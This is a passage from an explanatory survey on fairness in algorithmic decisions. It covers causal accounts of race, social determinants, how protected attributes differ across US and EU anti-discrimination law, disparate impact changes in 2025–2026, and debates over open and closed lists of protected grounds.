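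The object can't change from red to blue without also changing shade, so "red" and "crimson" can't be separate variables in one diagram, but they can belong to two diagrams at different levels of detail. A rule connects the diagrams by matching crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The rule works if every way of turning a red object blue has the same effect on the bird.

On one account, race is related to its components, which might include ancestry, names and schooling, roughly as red is related to its shades. Mossé and colleagues apply this account to an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. On this account, changing the name can reveal an effect of race, even if names are part of what race is.

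People are less simple than the bird example because changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a CV might affect callbacks by a different amount from changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues call it an open question whether any plausible account of race can meet their condition across different contexts, even approximately.

Researchers also have to choose which components to change. In the admissions table, changing an applicant's sex while keeping the department fixed has no effect. If we also change the department to match the choices typical of the other sex, the effect is 20 points. Mossé and colleagues say that such choices are partly moral. For example, an auditor might send a man and a woman to job interviews in identical skirts to learn how employers treat men who break conventions of dress, even if she thinks that clothes are related to gender.

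This reply allows the causal claim that someone was rejected because of her sex. But the direct effect is still not a neutral measure of discrimination, because anyone who uses it has to justify what they hold fixed.

### Race as several variables

Other defenders of causal methods change what they study. Greiner and Rubin study the perception of race instead of race itself. Sen and Wasow treat race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which an experimenter can alter. Hanna and colleagues apply a similar idea to measurement. They build on Roth's distinction between the race a person identifies with and the race others see, and argue that race is "not a single variable". The table lists some of the versions of race that researchers can choose from, with outcomes that each may suit.

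| Version of race | Usual measurement | What it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Open question about how the person identifies | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | Boxes on a form | Population change, rates of illness |
| Observed from appearance | Interviewer's first impression | Racial profiling |
| Observed from interaction | Interviewer's judgement after a conversation | Discrimination in work and housing |
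| Reflected | Question about what race others assume the person to be | Perceived discrimination |
| Physical appearance | Skin colour, hair texture and similar features | Discrimination, residential segregation |

Fairness researchers have often skipped this choice. One of the field's best-known disputes was about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it gave Black and white defendants high scores at different rates. The analysis used racial classifications from a sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and one of the reporters later told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the office had assigned them. Without that information, researchers cannot tell how well the records would suit a study of profiling.

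The same problem affects comparisons over time. The 1960 US census replaced interviewers' judgements of race with self-identification, so racial figures from before and after the change partly measure different things.

This criticism is easier to act on than Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's. Researchers can accept it and still compare outcomes by race, as long as they explain which version of race they measured and why.

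### Circumstances and social determinants

School funding and pollution are social in another way, because they are features of places and institutions that people share by living or studying there. Tang and colleagues call such conditions *social determinants*. A social determinant must describe a context, not an individual, and social forces such as investment or policy must largely explain how it varies between contexts. If it is an average or total over a group, the group's boundaries must not depend on its members' characteristics.

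School funding per pupil within a zip code is a social determinant, but the zip code itself is only an administrative label. As Tang and colleagues point out, a government can improve the schools in a zip code, but nobody can improve a zip code. The racial composition of a zip code area is also a social determinant. The racial composition of a district on the old "redlining" maps is a proxy for race, not a social determinant, because officials drew those boundaries partly according to residents' race.

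Tang and colleagues use Californian census data to show that a test based only on race and sex can miss large differences within one demographic group. Among African American women, median annual income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. These figures do not establish that the areas caused the differences, because women with low incomes may have moved to deprived areas when they could not afford to live elsewhere.

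Tang and colleagues also studied about 45,000 patients of one American healthcare system. The median age at first breast cancer screening differed by nearly five years between White women in poorer areas and those in richer areas, although the system used the same guideline everywhere. In a simulation of 10,000 screenings in a poor region, early detections rose from about 1,367 to 1,461 when women followed the richer region's pattern of screening ages. Tang and colleagues do not present these results as proof that particular barriers caused the difference.

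Tang and colleagues propose a test called *Social Determinant Parity*, which would compare a system's outcomes across areas with different levels of deprivation or access to services. Many standard datasets could not support this test. For example, the Adult dataset, a common benchmark for fairness methods, contains no addresses. Because addresses can identify people, the proposal would keep them in restricted storage and give developers less revealing information, such as an area's deprivation score.

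It could also change the remedies that researchers recommend. In Tang and colleagues' model of college admissions, a college reserves places for an underrepresented minority. Minority applicants from a rich region can use these places. Majority applicants from a poor region faced the same local disadvantages as their minority neighbours, but they must compete for the remaining places with better-prepared applicants from the rich region. The model assumes that race makes no difference to academic preparation among applicants from the same region, so it leaves out discrimination within a school, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge.

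One objection is that area deprivation is just another sensitive attribute. Mathematically this is largely true, since a parity test can compare deprived and wealthy areas as easily as women and men. Tang and colleagues answer that their purpose is to find the conditions that produce disadvantage, including those that people of different races share. Another objection is that the causal effect of race already includes the effects of neighbourhoods and schools. Tang and colleagues reply that changing race in a diagram is not the same as changing a school's budget, and that pollution can harm people for reasons unrelated to their race.

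Tang and colleagues treat race as a property of the individual and school funding as a property of the place. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument raises a harder problem for this distinction, because on a thick view of race, living in a segregated and underfunded neighbourhood may be part of what it is to be Black in the United States. An education official can find out which schools need money without settling whether it is. But the official has to settle that question to justify subtracting the effect of neighbourhood from a racial gap in exam results and counting only the remainder as racial injustice.

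## Protected attributes in law and why they vary by setting

A law protects an attribute only in the settings that law covers, though people often call an attribute such as age "protected" without naming the law or the setting. In the United States, an employer who rejects a 58-year-old because of her age usually breaks federal law, but a landlord who rejects her for the same reason does not violate the Fair Housing Act.

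To say precisely that the law protects an attribute, one must specify the statute, the setting, the forbidden conduct and the people covered. For example, the US Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) forbids employers with at least 20 employees from refusing someone a job because of age, if that person is 40 or older. Changing any one of these four elements can change whether a person is protected. The ADEA does not protect a 38-year-old, or a 58-year-old who applies to a firm with 17 employees. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race and sex at work, does apply to a firm of that size because its threshold is 15 employees.

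The forbidden conduct is the easiest of the four to overlook. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bans direct discrimination, but it also requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for disabled applicants, such as extra time on a typing test. An employer who treats a disabled applicant like everyone else may therefore break the law, and equal shortlisting rates would not reveal it. The rules on pay also differ by statute. As Wang notes, the Equal Pay Act covers differences between women and men but not between races. A woman who sues under it must show that the jobs she compares are substantially similar, but not that her employer meant to discriminate. Title VII covers pay differences by race as well as sex, and does not require the jobs to be similar.

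When a government uses an attribute, the Constitution also applies, and it limits the use of some attributes more strictly than others. Wang explains that a racial classification must be narrowly tailored to a "compelling" government interest, while a classification by sex need only be substantially related to an "important" one. For age and disability, courts usually ask only whether the government had a rational reason for the classification. A public agency that adjusted a model's scores by race would therefore need a stronger justification than one that adjusted them by sex.

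### One applicant in three settings

Ruth Delgado, a hypothetical applicant, is 58 and divorced. She has multiple sclerosis, receives food stamps and has legal custody of her nine-year-old grandson. In the same month, she applies for an office job, a car loan and a rental flat.

Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA cover employment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers lending, and the U.S. Code lists its protected attributes as race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of rights under consumer credit law. The Fair Housing Act covers housing. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) lists that Act's protected attributes as race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. Familial status means, roughly, having a child under 18 in the household.

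| Fact about Delgado | Job | Car loan | Rented flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Yes (Title VII) | Yes (ECOA) | Yes (Fair Housing Act) |
| Aged 58 | Yes (ADEA) | Yes, with exceptions (ECOA) | No |
| Multiple sclerosis | Yes (ADA) | Not in ECOA | Yes (Fair Housing Act) |
| Divorced | No | Yes (ECOA) | No |
| Custody of her grandson | No | No | Yes (Fair Housing Act) |
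| Food stamps | No | Yes (ECOA) | No |

Only the five attributes in the first row are protected in every column. The landlord may not reject Delgado for having a child with her, but federal housing law allows him to reject her for being divorced. The lender must ignore the divorce, but ECOA does not prohibit it from considering the child.

Some of the entries need qualification. An employer that rejected divorced women but hired divorced men would be discriminating by sex, even though marital status is not on Title VII's list. A separate part of the ADA covers businesses open to the public, including banks, so a bank could not refuse Delgado entry because of her illness. States and cities can also add attributes, and some forbid landlords to reject tenants because of their source of income, which could protect her if a landlord objected to her food stamps or to a housing voucher.

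The settings can also overlap. If Delgado wanted a mortgage instead of a car loan, both ECOA and the Fair Housing Act would apply, because the Fair Housing Act covers the financing of homes as well as their sale and rental. The lender would have to disregard every fact in the table, subject to ECOA's exceptions for age. A dataset that combined mortgage and car loan applications would therefore contain applications with different lists of protected attributes.

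### The same pattern in the European Union

EU discrimination law is also uneven, because each directive, a law that member states must put into effect through their own legislation, covers only certain attributes in certain settings. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers racial or ethnic origin in work, education, healthcare, social security, and goods and services, including housing. The Employment Equality Directive of the same year covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment and vocational training. Separate directives cover sex discrimination at work, in social security, and in goods and services.

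| Setting | Racial or ethnic origin | Sex | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment and vocational training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Social security and healthcare | Yes | Partly | No |
| School education | Yes | No | No |
| Goods, services and housing | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | No |

The EU's Racial Equality Directive requires every member state to prohibit landlords from refusing tenants because they are Roma. No EU equality directive requires the same protection for tenants refused because they are Muslim or gay. The directives set a minimum, and many member states have extended their own laws to cover religion and sexual orientation in housing and services.

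In July 2008 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a directive to fill most of the gaps in the last column. It would have extended the ban on discrimination by religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation to social protection, education, and goods and services. The European Parliament supported the proposal in 2009, but every national government in the Council also had to agree, and some objected to the cost or to EU involvement in schools and social policy. In February 2025 the Commission listed it among the proposals it intended to withdraw, because it saw no prospect of agreement. The listing did not itself withdraw the proposal, but the proposal has no legal force unless the Council adopts it.

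### Why settings have different lists

Much of the variation arose because legislators were usually responding to a particular abuse. Title VII followed nationwide demands to end racial discrimination and segregation, as Bogen and colleagues recount. Congress passed the ADEA in 1967, after a Labor Department report found that many employers set upper age limits for new staff. The Fair Housing Act became law in April 1968, a week after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. Congress added sex to it in 1974, and disability and familial status in 1988. Before familial status was protected, a federal survey in 1980 had found that about a quarter of rental units did not accept children.

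Bogen and colleagues trace the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (ECOA, 1974) to a time when lenders required unmarried women to find male cosigners. Its purpose clause mentions only "sex or marital status", and Congress added race, age and the other attributes two years later. That history explains why marital status is protected in credit law but not in Title VII, which Congress wrote a decade before ECOA to address other abuses.

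Timing also partly explains the EU's pattern. The Racial Equality Directive passed in only about seven months, very quick for a law that needs unanimity. Jörg Haider's far-right Freedom Party had joined Austria's government in early 2000, and other governments wanted to show that they opposed racism. No similar event led governments to agree on a ban on religious or age discrimination in housing.

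The lists also differ for a more principled reason, which is that an attribute can be legitimately relevant to one decision and not to another. Age, for example, can be relevant to credit. A 16-year-old generally can't make a binding loan contract, so ECOA prohibits age discrimination only against applicants who have the capacity to contract. It also allows a credit scoring system to use age if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound", but not to count an elderly applicant's age against her. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, defines "elderly" as 62 or over. A lender could therefore give a 25-year-old fewer points than a 45-year-old if the data supported it, but could not give a 65-year-old fewer points because of her age. ECOA has no such exception for race, even when the statistics are accurate.

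Insurers have long argued that sex belongs with age in this respect. Women live longer on average, and young men have more serious car accidents than young women. When the EU banned sex discrimination in goods and services in 2004, it let member states exempt insurance if sex was a determining factor in the risk and the insurer had accurate data. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged the exemption, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. The exemption had no time limit, so it could have indefinitely prevented the equal treatment in insurance that was the directive's stated purpose.

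After the *Test-Achats* ruling, a careful woman of 20 may well pay more for car insurance, because her premium now helps to cover the accidents of men her age. The argument against pricing by sex is that even an accurate group average is a poor reason to charge someone more for belonging to a group they cannot change. The same argument applies to age, but EU insurers may still price by age. The Employment Equality Directive does not cover insurance sold to the public, so the Court did not have to decide whether age is a fairer basis for a premium than sex.

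The ruling also allowed insurers to keep using some proxies for sex. In guidelines published later in 2011, the Commission said that car insurers could still charge more for cars with powerful engines, even if men tend to drive them. The insurer needs a real reason to use engine size and may not use it as a hidden way to price by sex.

The US Supreme Court had already considered a similar question about employment in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). A public employer required women to pay about 15 percent more than men into its pension fund because they would, on average, draw pensions for longer. The Court held that this violated Title VII because the statute protects individuals, and no one could know whether a particular woman would live longer than a particular man. State law, rather than Title VII, governs policies that people buy directly from insurers,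 and many states let insurers consider sex for some types of insurance. An insurer could therefore be allowed to price an annuity using the same life expectancy figures that an employer could not use to set pension contributions.

Legitimate relevance does not explain every difference in the tables. Having a child at home has no obvious bearing on whether someone can do an office job, yet the federal employment statutes don't protect familial status. Likewise, there is no good reason to protect Delgado's multiple sclerosis when she applies for a mortgage but not when she applies for a car loan. Researchers therefore can't infer from an attribute's absence from a statute that lawmakers considered it and found it a fair basis for the decision.

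### Protected attributes and protected groups

A *protected group* is the set of people who can claim a law's protection for a given attribute. Who belongs to this group depends on the statute, though many papers assume it is always the disadvantaged part of the population.

Protection is *symmetric* if people can claim it whatever their value of the attribute. Title VII protects "any individual" from discrimination because of race or sex, so it protects white applicants as well as Black ones, and men as well as women. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2025 in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, applied for a management post that went to a lesbian colleague. The department then demoted her and gave her old job to a gay man. She sued under Title VII, whose ban on sex discrimination has covered sexual orientation since the Court's 2020 ruling in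 *Bostock v. Clayton County*.

The lower court rejected her claim under a rule that required plaintiffs from majority groups, like her, to show additional "background circumstances", such as statistics suggesting that the employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down this extra requirement. It did not decide whether the department had discriminated against Ames, and its reasoning concerned only direct discrimination.

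Protection is *asymmetric* if only some people can claim it. The ADEA covers only people aged 40 and over, and even within that group it allows employers to favour older workers over younger ones. The Supreme Court held this in *General Dynamics Land Systems v. Cline* (2004), where workers in their forties complained that their employer had kept a retirement benefit only for those over 50. The EU's Employment Equality Directive, by contrast, protects people of any age. In 2010 the Court of Justice ruled against a German law that ignored work done before the age of 25 when calculating notice periods.

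Disability law is also asymmetric. Since 2008 the ADA has expressly barred claims that an employer treated someone worse for not being disabled. However, it does protect some people without a disability. An employer may not reject a healthy applicant because he wrongly believes she has a serious impairment, or because her husband has one. The Fair Housing Act's protection for familial status is similarly asymmetric, covering households with children but not couples without them.

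Discrimination law can protect people outside the targeted group. In a Bulgarian town, an electricity company placed meters about six metres up in a mostly Roma district, where residents could not read them, and below two metres elsewhere. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district, was not Roma. In its 2015 *CHEZ* judgment, the Court of Justice held that the Racial Equality Directive covered her too, because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours. In a dataset that recorded only each customer's ethnicity, she would have been in the non-Roma comparison group.

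Wang quotes a wording common in fairness papers, in which A is the protected attribute and "A = 1 is the privileged group". This merges three separate matters: which attribute the law names, who may bring a claim, and which group is better off in society. People of any race or sex may bring a race or sex claim under Title VII, so it makes no legal difference which group is coded as 1. If the employer in the earlier shortlisting example had favoured women instead of men, the men could bring a claim just as the women could.

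The formula goes wrong in another way for age, because age has more than two relevant values. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from each of three age groups.

| Age of applicants | Shortlisted |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 35 of 100 |
| 40 to 49 | 50 of 100 |
| 50 and over | 20 of 100 |

An employer that shortlists 35 percent of applicants under 40 and 35 percent of those over 40 has perfect parity on a test that splits applicants at that age. But it may still have shortlisted applicants in their forties two and a half times as often as those over 50. If it did so because of their age, the older applicants have a claim, since the US Supreme Court held in *O'Connor v. Consolidated Coin Caterers* (1996) that age discrimination can be unlawful even when the person favoured is also over 40. If a neutral rule caused the difference, the result may depend on where the applicants live. One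 federal appeals court has accepted disparate impact claims on behalf of workers over 50, while others have compared only everyone over 40 with everyone under 40.

The best correction is to have A record each person's group without marking any group as privileged. The paper can then state separately which comparisons the statute allows. For race, Title VII allows comparisons between any two groups, in either direction. The ADEA allows only comparisons in which an older person aged 40 or over does worse than a younger one. Researchers can still claim that a group is privileged, but they need social and historical evidence for it.

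Wang similarly criticizes a popular test of language models for comparing people over 60 with younger people, and recommends the ADEA's threshold of 40 as better grounded. She is right about hiring decisions, but the test also includes decisions about loans. A threshold of 40 would be arbitrary for loans because the relevant statute, ECOA, has no threshold at 40, and its special rule for elderly applicants begins at 62.

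### Indirect discrimination in US federal law after 2025

US federal law has never applied disparate impact, its nearest equivalent to indirect discrimination, to every protected attribute. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that constitutional claims require intentional discrimination. It adds that the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act expressly bars disparate impact claims. Where such claims exist, they usually have three steps, which the briefing illustrates with a stockroom employer that hires only people at least six feet tall:

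1. The applicants show that this particular rule causes a substantial disadvantage, in this case by excluding far more women than men.
2. The employer shows that the rule serves a legitimate need, such as reaching the top shelves.
3. The applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would also meet the need, such as providing step stools.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". An executive order can change what agencies investigate and what their regulations require, but it can't repeal a statute or stop private lawsuits. The order's effect on each protection therefore depends on how much that protection depends on agencies rather than the statute.

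**Employment.** Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, giving the protection for race, colour, religion, sex and national origin a firm statutory basis. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, describes how the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, concluding in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the EEOC's longstanding guidelines are unconstitutional. By October, the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Many fairness toolkits use the 80 percent rule of thumb from these guidelines.

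The Office of Legal Counsel would keep the three steps but make them much easier for employers. An employer would only need to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the law would presume that tests and background checks are related to the job. Under the EEOC's guidelines, if a rule requiring ten years of unbroken employment excluded too many women, the employer would need evidence that the rule helped identify good workers. Under the new reading, a plausible connection with reliability might be enough.

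The opinion's main argument is that disparate impact pushes employers into direct discrimination. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The firefighters sued and won because the city lacked strong evidence that using the exam would have made it liable. Fairness researchers face a similar problem when they propose different score thresholds for different races, since symmetric protection also covers the people whose thresholds go up.

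This tension is real, but it does not show that employers must choose between the two kinds of discrimination. An employer can often replace a bad test for everyone before using it, without basing any decision on an individual's race. The argument is also much weaker outside race, because it relies on the Constitution's strict limits on racial classifications, and courts are far more tolerant of laws that take account of age or disability. Even if the Supreme Court adopted the opinion's reasoning for Title VII, the ADA's ban on unjustified tests that screen out disabled applicants would not obviously become invalid too.

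For now, the opinion does not bind any court. In *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advises employers that they can still be liable under Title VII and should expect defendants to use the department's arguments.

Age has weaker protection. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act in 2005, but an employer can defeat one by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it need not consider less harmful alternatives. Some appeals courts also limit these claims to existing employees. Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer, applied for a job that asked for three to seven years' experience, and the employer hired a 29-year-old. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Chicago held that the Act's disparate impact provision does not protect job applicants. In the states under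 that court, existing employees can still challenge a neutral experience limit at their own workplace, but applicants cannot.

**Housing.** The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so these claims do not depend on HUD's regulations. In January 2026 HUD proposed removing its disparate impact rule. If it does, tenants would lose a detailed federal standard and probably some help from the agency, but they could still sue over disparate impact based on any of the act's seven protected attributes, including disability and familial status.

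**Credit.** The legal basis for disparate impact is least certain here. As the lawyers de Kervor and Levine note, agencies have applied disparate impact to ECOA, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Act covers it. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau.

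The dispute is partly about wording. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* reports the Bureau's view that ECOA, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not permit tests based on effects. Title VII has a clause about practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, which The Leadership Conference's *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources* cites as a sign that Congress cared about effects. ECOA has no similar clause and forbids discrimination "on the basis of" each attribute. But Regulation B had stated for decades that ECOA's legislative history indicates Congress intended an effects test for credit. That history is reasonable evidence of what Congress meant, though recent Supreme Court majorities have given more weight to a statute's text.

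Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced one that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second. The plaintiffs also object to new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and to the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit.

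**Federally funded programmes.** Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination based on race, colour or national origin by bodies that receive federal money, such as schools and transport authorities. Since 2001 private plaintiffs have been unable to bring disparate impact claims under it, so such claims depended on agencies' own rules. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). A pupil can still complain about intentional discrimination. But if a school's neutral discipline policy leads to far more suspensions of Black pupils than white pupils, the disparity alone cannot be challenged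 through a private Title VI lawsuit or under the Education Department's rules.

| Attribute and setting | Legal basis for disparate impact claims | Position of federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin at work | Title VII's text | EEOC has stopped investigations and proposed to rescind its guidelines |
| Age 40 and over at work | Supreme Court ruling, with an easier defence; some courts exclude applicants | EEOC has stopped investigations |
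| Disability at work | The ADA's text | EEOC has stopped investigations |
| Seven attributes in housing | Supreme Court ruling | HUD has proposed to remove its rule |
| ECOA's attributes in credit | No Supreme Court ruling | CFPB has removed it from Regulation B; two lawsuits |
| Race, colour, national origin in federally funded programmes | Agency rules only | Justice, Transportation and Education have rescinded their rules |

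State law can still provide protections that federal agencies no longer do. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance.

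The Fair Housing Act also protects mortgage applicants. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under that act, and expects the CFPB's rule to matter most for credit cards, car loans and other lending outside it. But the act's list of protected attributes doesn't include age, marital status or public assistance. If a mortgage lender refused to count food stamps as income because it disliked people on benefits, Delgado could still sue for direct discrimination under ECOA. If a neutral rule about length of employment excluded most applicants on public assistance, her federal claim would depend on whether a court rejected the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

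## Why protected attributes differ between countries

New Zealand law forbids employers to reject applicants because of their political opinions. The *Canadian Human Rights Act* (1985), the federal statute that governs banks, does not cover political opinion, but it does protect people with pardoned criminal convictions, which New Zealand's list omits. Anyone who moves a hiring program between countries may therefore have to test it for different attributes. Countries also disagree about whether courts may add to the list, which matters when a company sorts people by a characteristic that legislators did not consider.

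### Open, closed and semi-closed lists

*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) classifies discrimination laws by how they specify "grounds", the usual legal word for protected attributes.

- A *fully open* provision names no attributes. Article 20 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights simply makes everyone equal before the law.
- A *closed* list names every attribute it covers. The EU directives on direct discrimination take this form.
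- A *semi-closed* list gives examples. Article 21 of the Charter forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race or religion. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that also binds countries outside the EU, has similar wording and ends its list with "other status".

Some Dutch insurers charged customers more for car insurance if their flat number included a letter, as in 4A or 20C. Presumably the insurers' records showed more accidents among people at such addresses. Suppose a customer at 4A pays €60 a year more than a neighbour at number 6 who is like her in every other relevant way.

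Under a closed list, Visser has no claim for direct discrimination, because no directive mentions flat numbers. She could try to claim indirect discrimination if, say, people of Moroccan origin occupied 40 percent of the lettered flats but made up only 10 percent of the insurer's customers. The insurer would then have to justify the surcharge. If the lettered flats had the same mix of residents as everywhere else, she would have no claim under the directives.

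Under a semi-closed list, Visser could argue that her flat number resembles the listed attributes. This is harder than the phrase "other status" in Article 14 suggests, because the European Court of Human Rights interprets it in line with the named examples and does not accept every difference between people. A letter in a flat number has little in common with sex or religion. Her argument might be stronger if lettered flats were mostly cheap subdivisions of larger houses, since Article 14 also names property and social origin.

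Under a fully open provision, she would not need to make that argument. The court would ask only whether the insurer had a good reason to charge number 4A more than number 6, and reliable accident figures might be reason enough. Even under open provisions, courts usually demand much stronger reasons for treating people differently by ethnicity than by address.

However, Visser could not simply sue her insurer under Article 20. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The Convention binds governments, although a person can complain that a government failed to protect them from a company. The directives apply to companies through national law, but their lists of protected attributes are closed. The provisions that would help Visser most are therefore the hardest to use against a private firm.

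Exceptions to a ban can be open or closed too. The EU directives mostly allow direct discrimination only in situations they list, but they let a defendant offer any good justification for indirect discrimination. Age is unusual because an employer may justify even direct discrimination. A closed set of exceptions can push decision-makers into awkward reasoning. Dutch blood banks once turned away sexually active gay men because of the risk of HIV, and Dutch equality law had no public health exception for direct discrimination. The Equal Treatment Commission, which ruled on complaints, decided that the rule concerned sexual behaviour rather than sexual orientation, so it was indirect discrimination, which the blood banks could justify.

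### Four reasons for protecting an attribute

Legislators need a basis for choosing which attributes to protect, and courts need one for deciding whether a new attribute resembles those already protected. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give four reasons for treating an attribute as *suspect*, which means presuming it to be an unfair basis for a decision. An attribute may be suspect because people cannot change it, because decisions that use it usually come from prejudice or stereotypes, because the people who have it are vulnerable, or because society has a history of excluding them.

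Immutability is a good reason to protect race but a poor explanation for protecting religion, which is on almost every list even though people can convert or lose their faith. Immutability would also protect too much, since musical talent is largely beyond a person's control and music schools may select for it. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that religion is protected because it is so close to a person's identity that it is unreasonable to expect anyone to change it. On this view, the law should protect holding a belief more strongly than expressing it, and European courts have weighed the wearing of headscarves at work against an employer's wish to appear neutral. This explains religion well, but it replaces immutability with the importance of the choice, whether or not a person could choose differently.

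Prejudice cannot explain why the law also forbids relying on some accurate generalisations, such as the life expectancy figures in the *Manhart* pension case. Prejudice does not guarantee protection either. Many people hold stereotypes about fat people, but EU law does not protect obesity as a ground of its own. In *Kaltoft* (2014), a Danish childminder said his employer had dismissed him for his weight, and the EU's Court of Justice held that obesity could count only if it amounted to a disability.

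Vulnerability does not explain why the UK's *Equality Act 2010* protects people who are married or in a civil partnership, but not single people. History is a better explanation, because British employers once routinely dismissed women who married. People on low incomes have a much stronger claim to be vulnerable, but most national statutes do not list poverty as a protected attribute.

A history of exclusion does not determine which attributes the law protects. Employers have long shut out people with criminal records, yet few laws protect them. Canada and the EU Charter list genetic characteristics as protected, although employers have had little time to misuse them. If protection required a long record of exclusion, people would have to wait for it until the harm was widespread.

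None of the four reasons is necessary or sufficient for protecting an attribute. Together they predict the core of most lists (race, sex, religion and disability), but they leave much room for disagreement about attributes such as weight, poverty and marriage.

### Groups that algorithms create

Software can sort people into groups that none of the four reasons covers. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter considers groups such as dog owners and video gamers, which companies have used in advertising and which could also affect decisions about loans or jobs. She also considers groups with no ordinary name, such as people who move a computer mouse in similar ways. She is concerned with groups that do not correlate with a protected attribute, because the law on proxies and indirect discrimination can deal with those that do.

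Wachter accepts that groups such as dog owners usually fail the standard tests for protection, since dog owners can give up their dogs and have no history of oppression. She also doubts that the EU's Court of Justice would add such groups to the protected grounds, because it has rejected stronger candidates. In *Chacón Navas* (2006), it refused to add sickness to the grounds in the Employment Equality Directive. In *Parris* (2016), it refused to combine age and sexual orientation. David Parris, a lecturer in Dublin, could secure a pension for his partner only if they had married or formed a civil partnership before he turned 60, but Irish law did not recognise civil partnerships until he was 64. The rule disadvantaged gay men of his generation in particular. The Court held that combining the two grounds could not create a new category if there was no discrimination on either ground alone.

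Wachter's alternative is *artificial immutability*. An attribute is artificially immutable if people cannot control it because of how a system uses it, even though it is not fixed by birth or biology. Wachter names five sources of artificial immutability, which can all arise when a program scores a job applicant's eye movements during a video interview. The applicant may not know that the program tracks them (opacity). Even if the employer tells her that "engagement" counts, she does not know what a good score requires (vagueness), and the program may change its criteria (instability). She cannot control most of her eye movements (involuntariness), and there is no word for the group the program puts her in (lack of a social concept).

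In her view, discrimination law already exists to prevent this harm. People cannot plan their lives or compete for jobs and loans if they have no influence over the criteria. She wants criteria to be stable, transparent, ethically acceptable and supported by a demonstrable or at least intuitive link to the decision. Transparency alone would not be enough, because applicants who learn that their eye movements affect the decision still cannot do much about them.

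That last point is persuasive, but most of the five sources describe a decision procedure rather than a person. If the employer published a fixed, precise rule about eye movements, the opacity, vagueness and instability would disappear, though the applicant would be the same. These groups would also be hard to list in a statute, since some may exist for only a few weeks. Wachter's argument is therefore a better case for regulating how organisations choose their criteria than for adding new protected attributes.

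An open list would let such people go to court without any new theory, but it would reduce legal certainty. Companies need to know in advance what they may do, and an insurer with 200 variables in its pricing model would have to be ready to justify every one. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that courts could face many trivial cases, such as complaints about slightly different taxes on different cars, and that judges would make choices that elected legislators should make.

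Closed lists also leave much uncertainty, because any neutral rule might turn out to be indirect discrimination. But with a closed list, the insurer at least knows which attributes to check. It can test whether flat numbers correlate with ethnicity or sex, but it cannot test them against every attribute that a judge might one day recognise under an open list.

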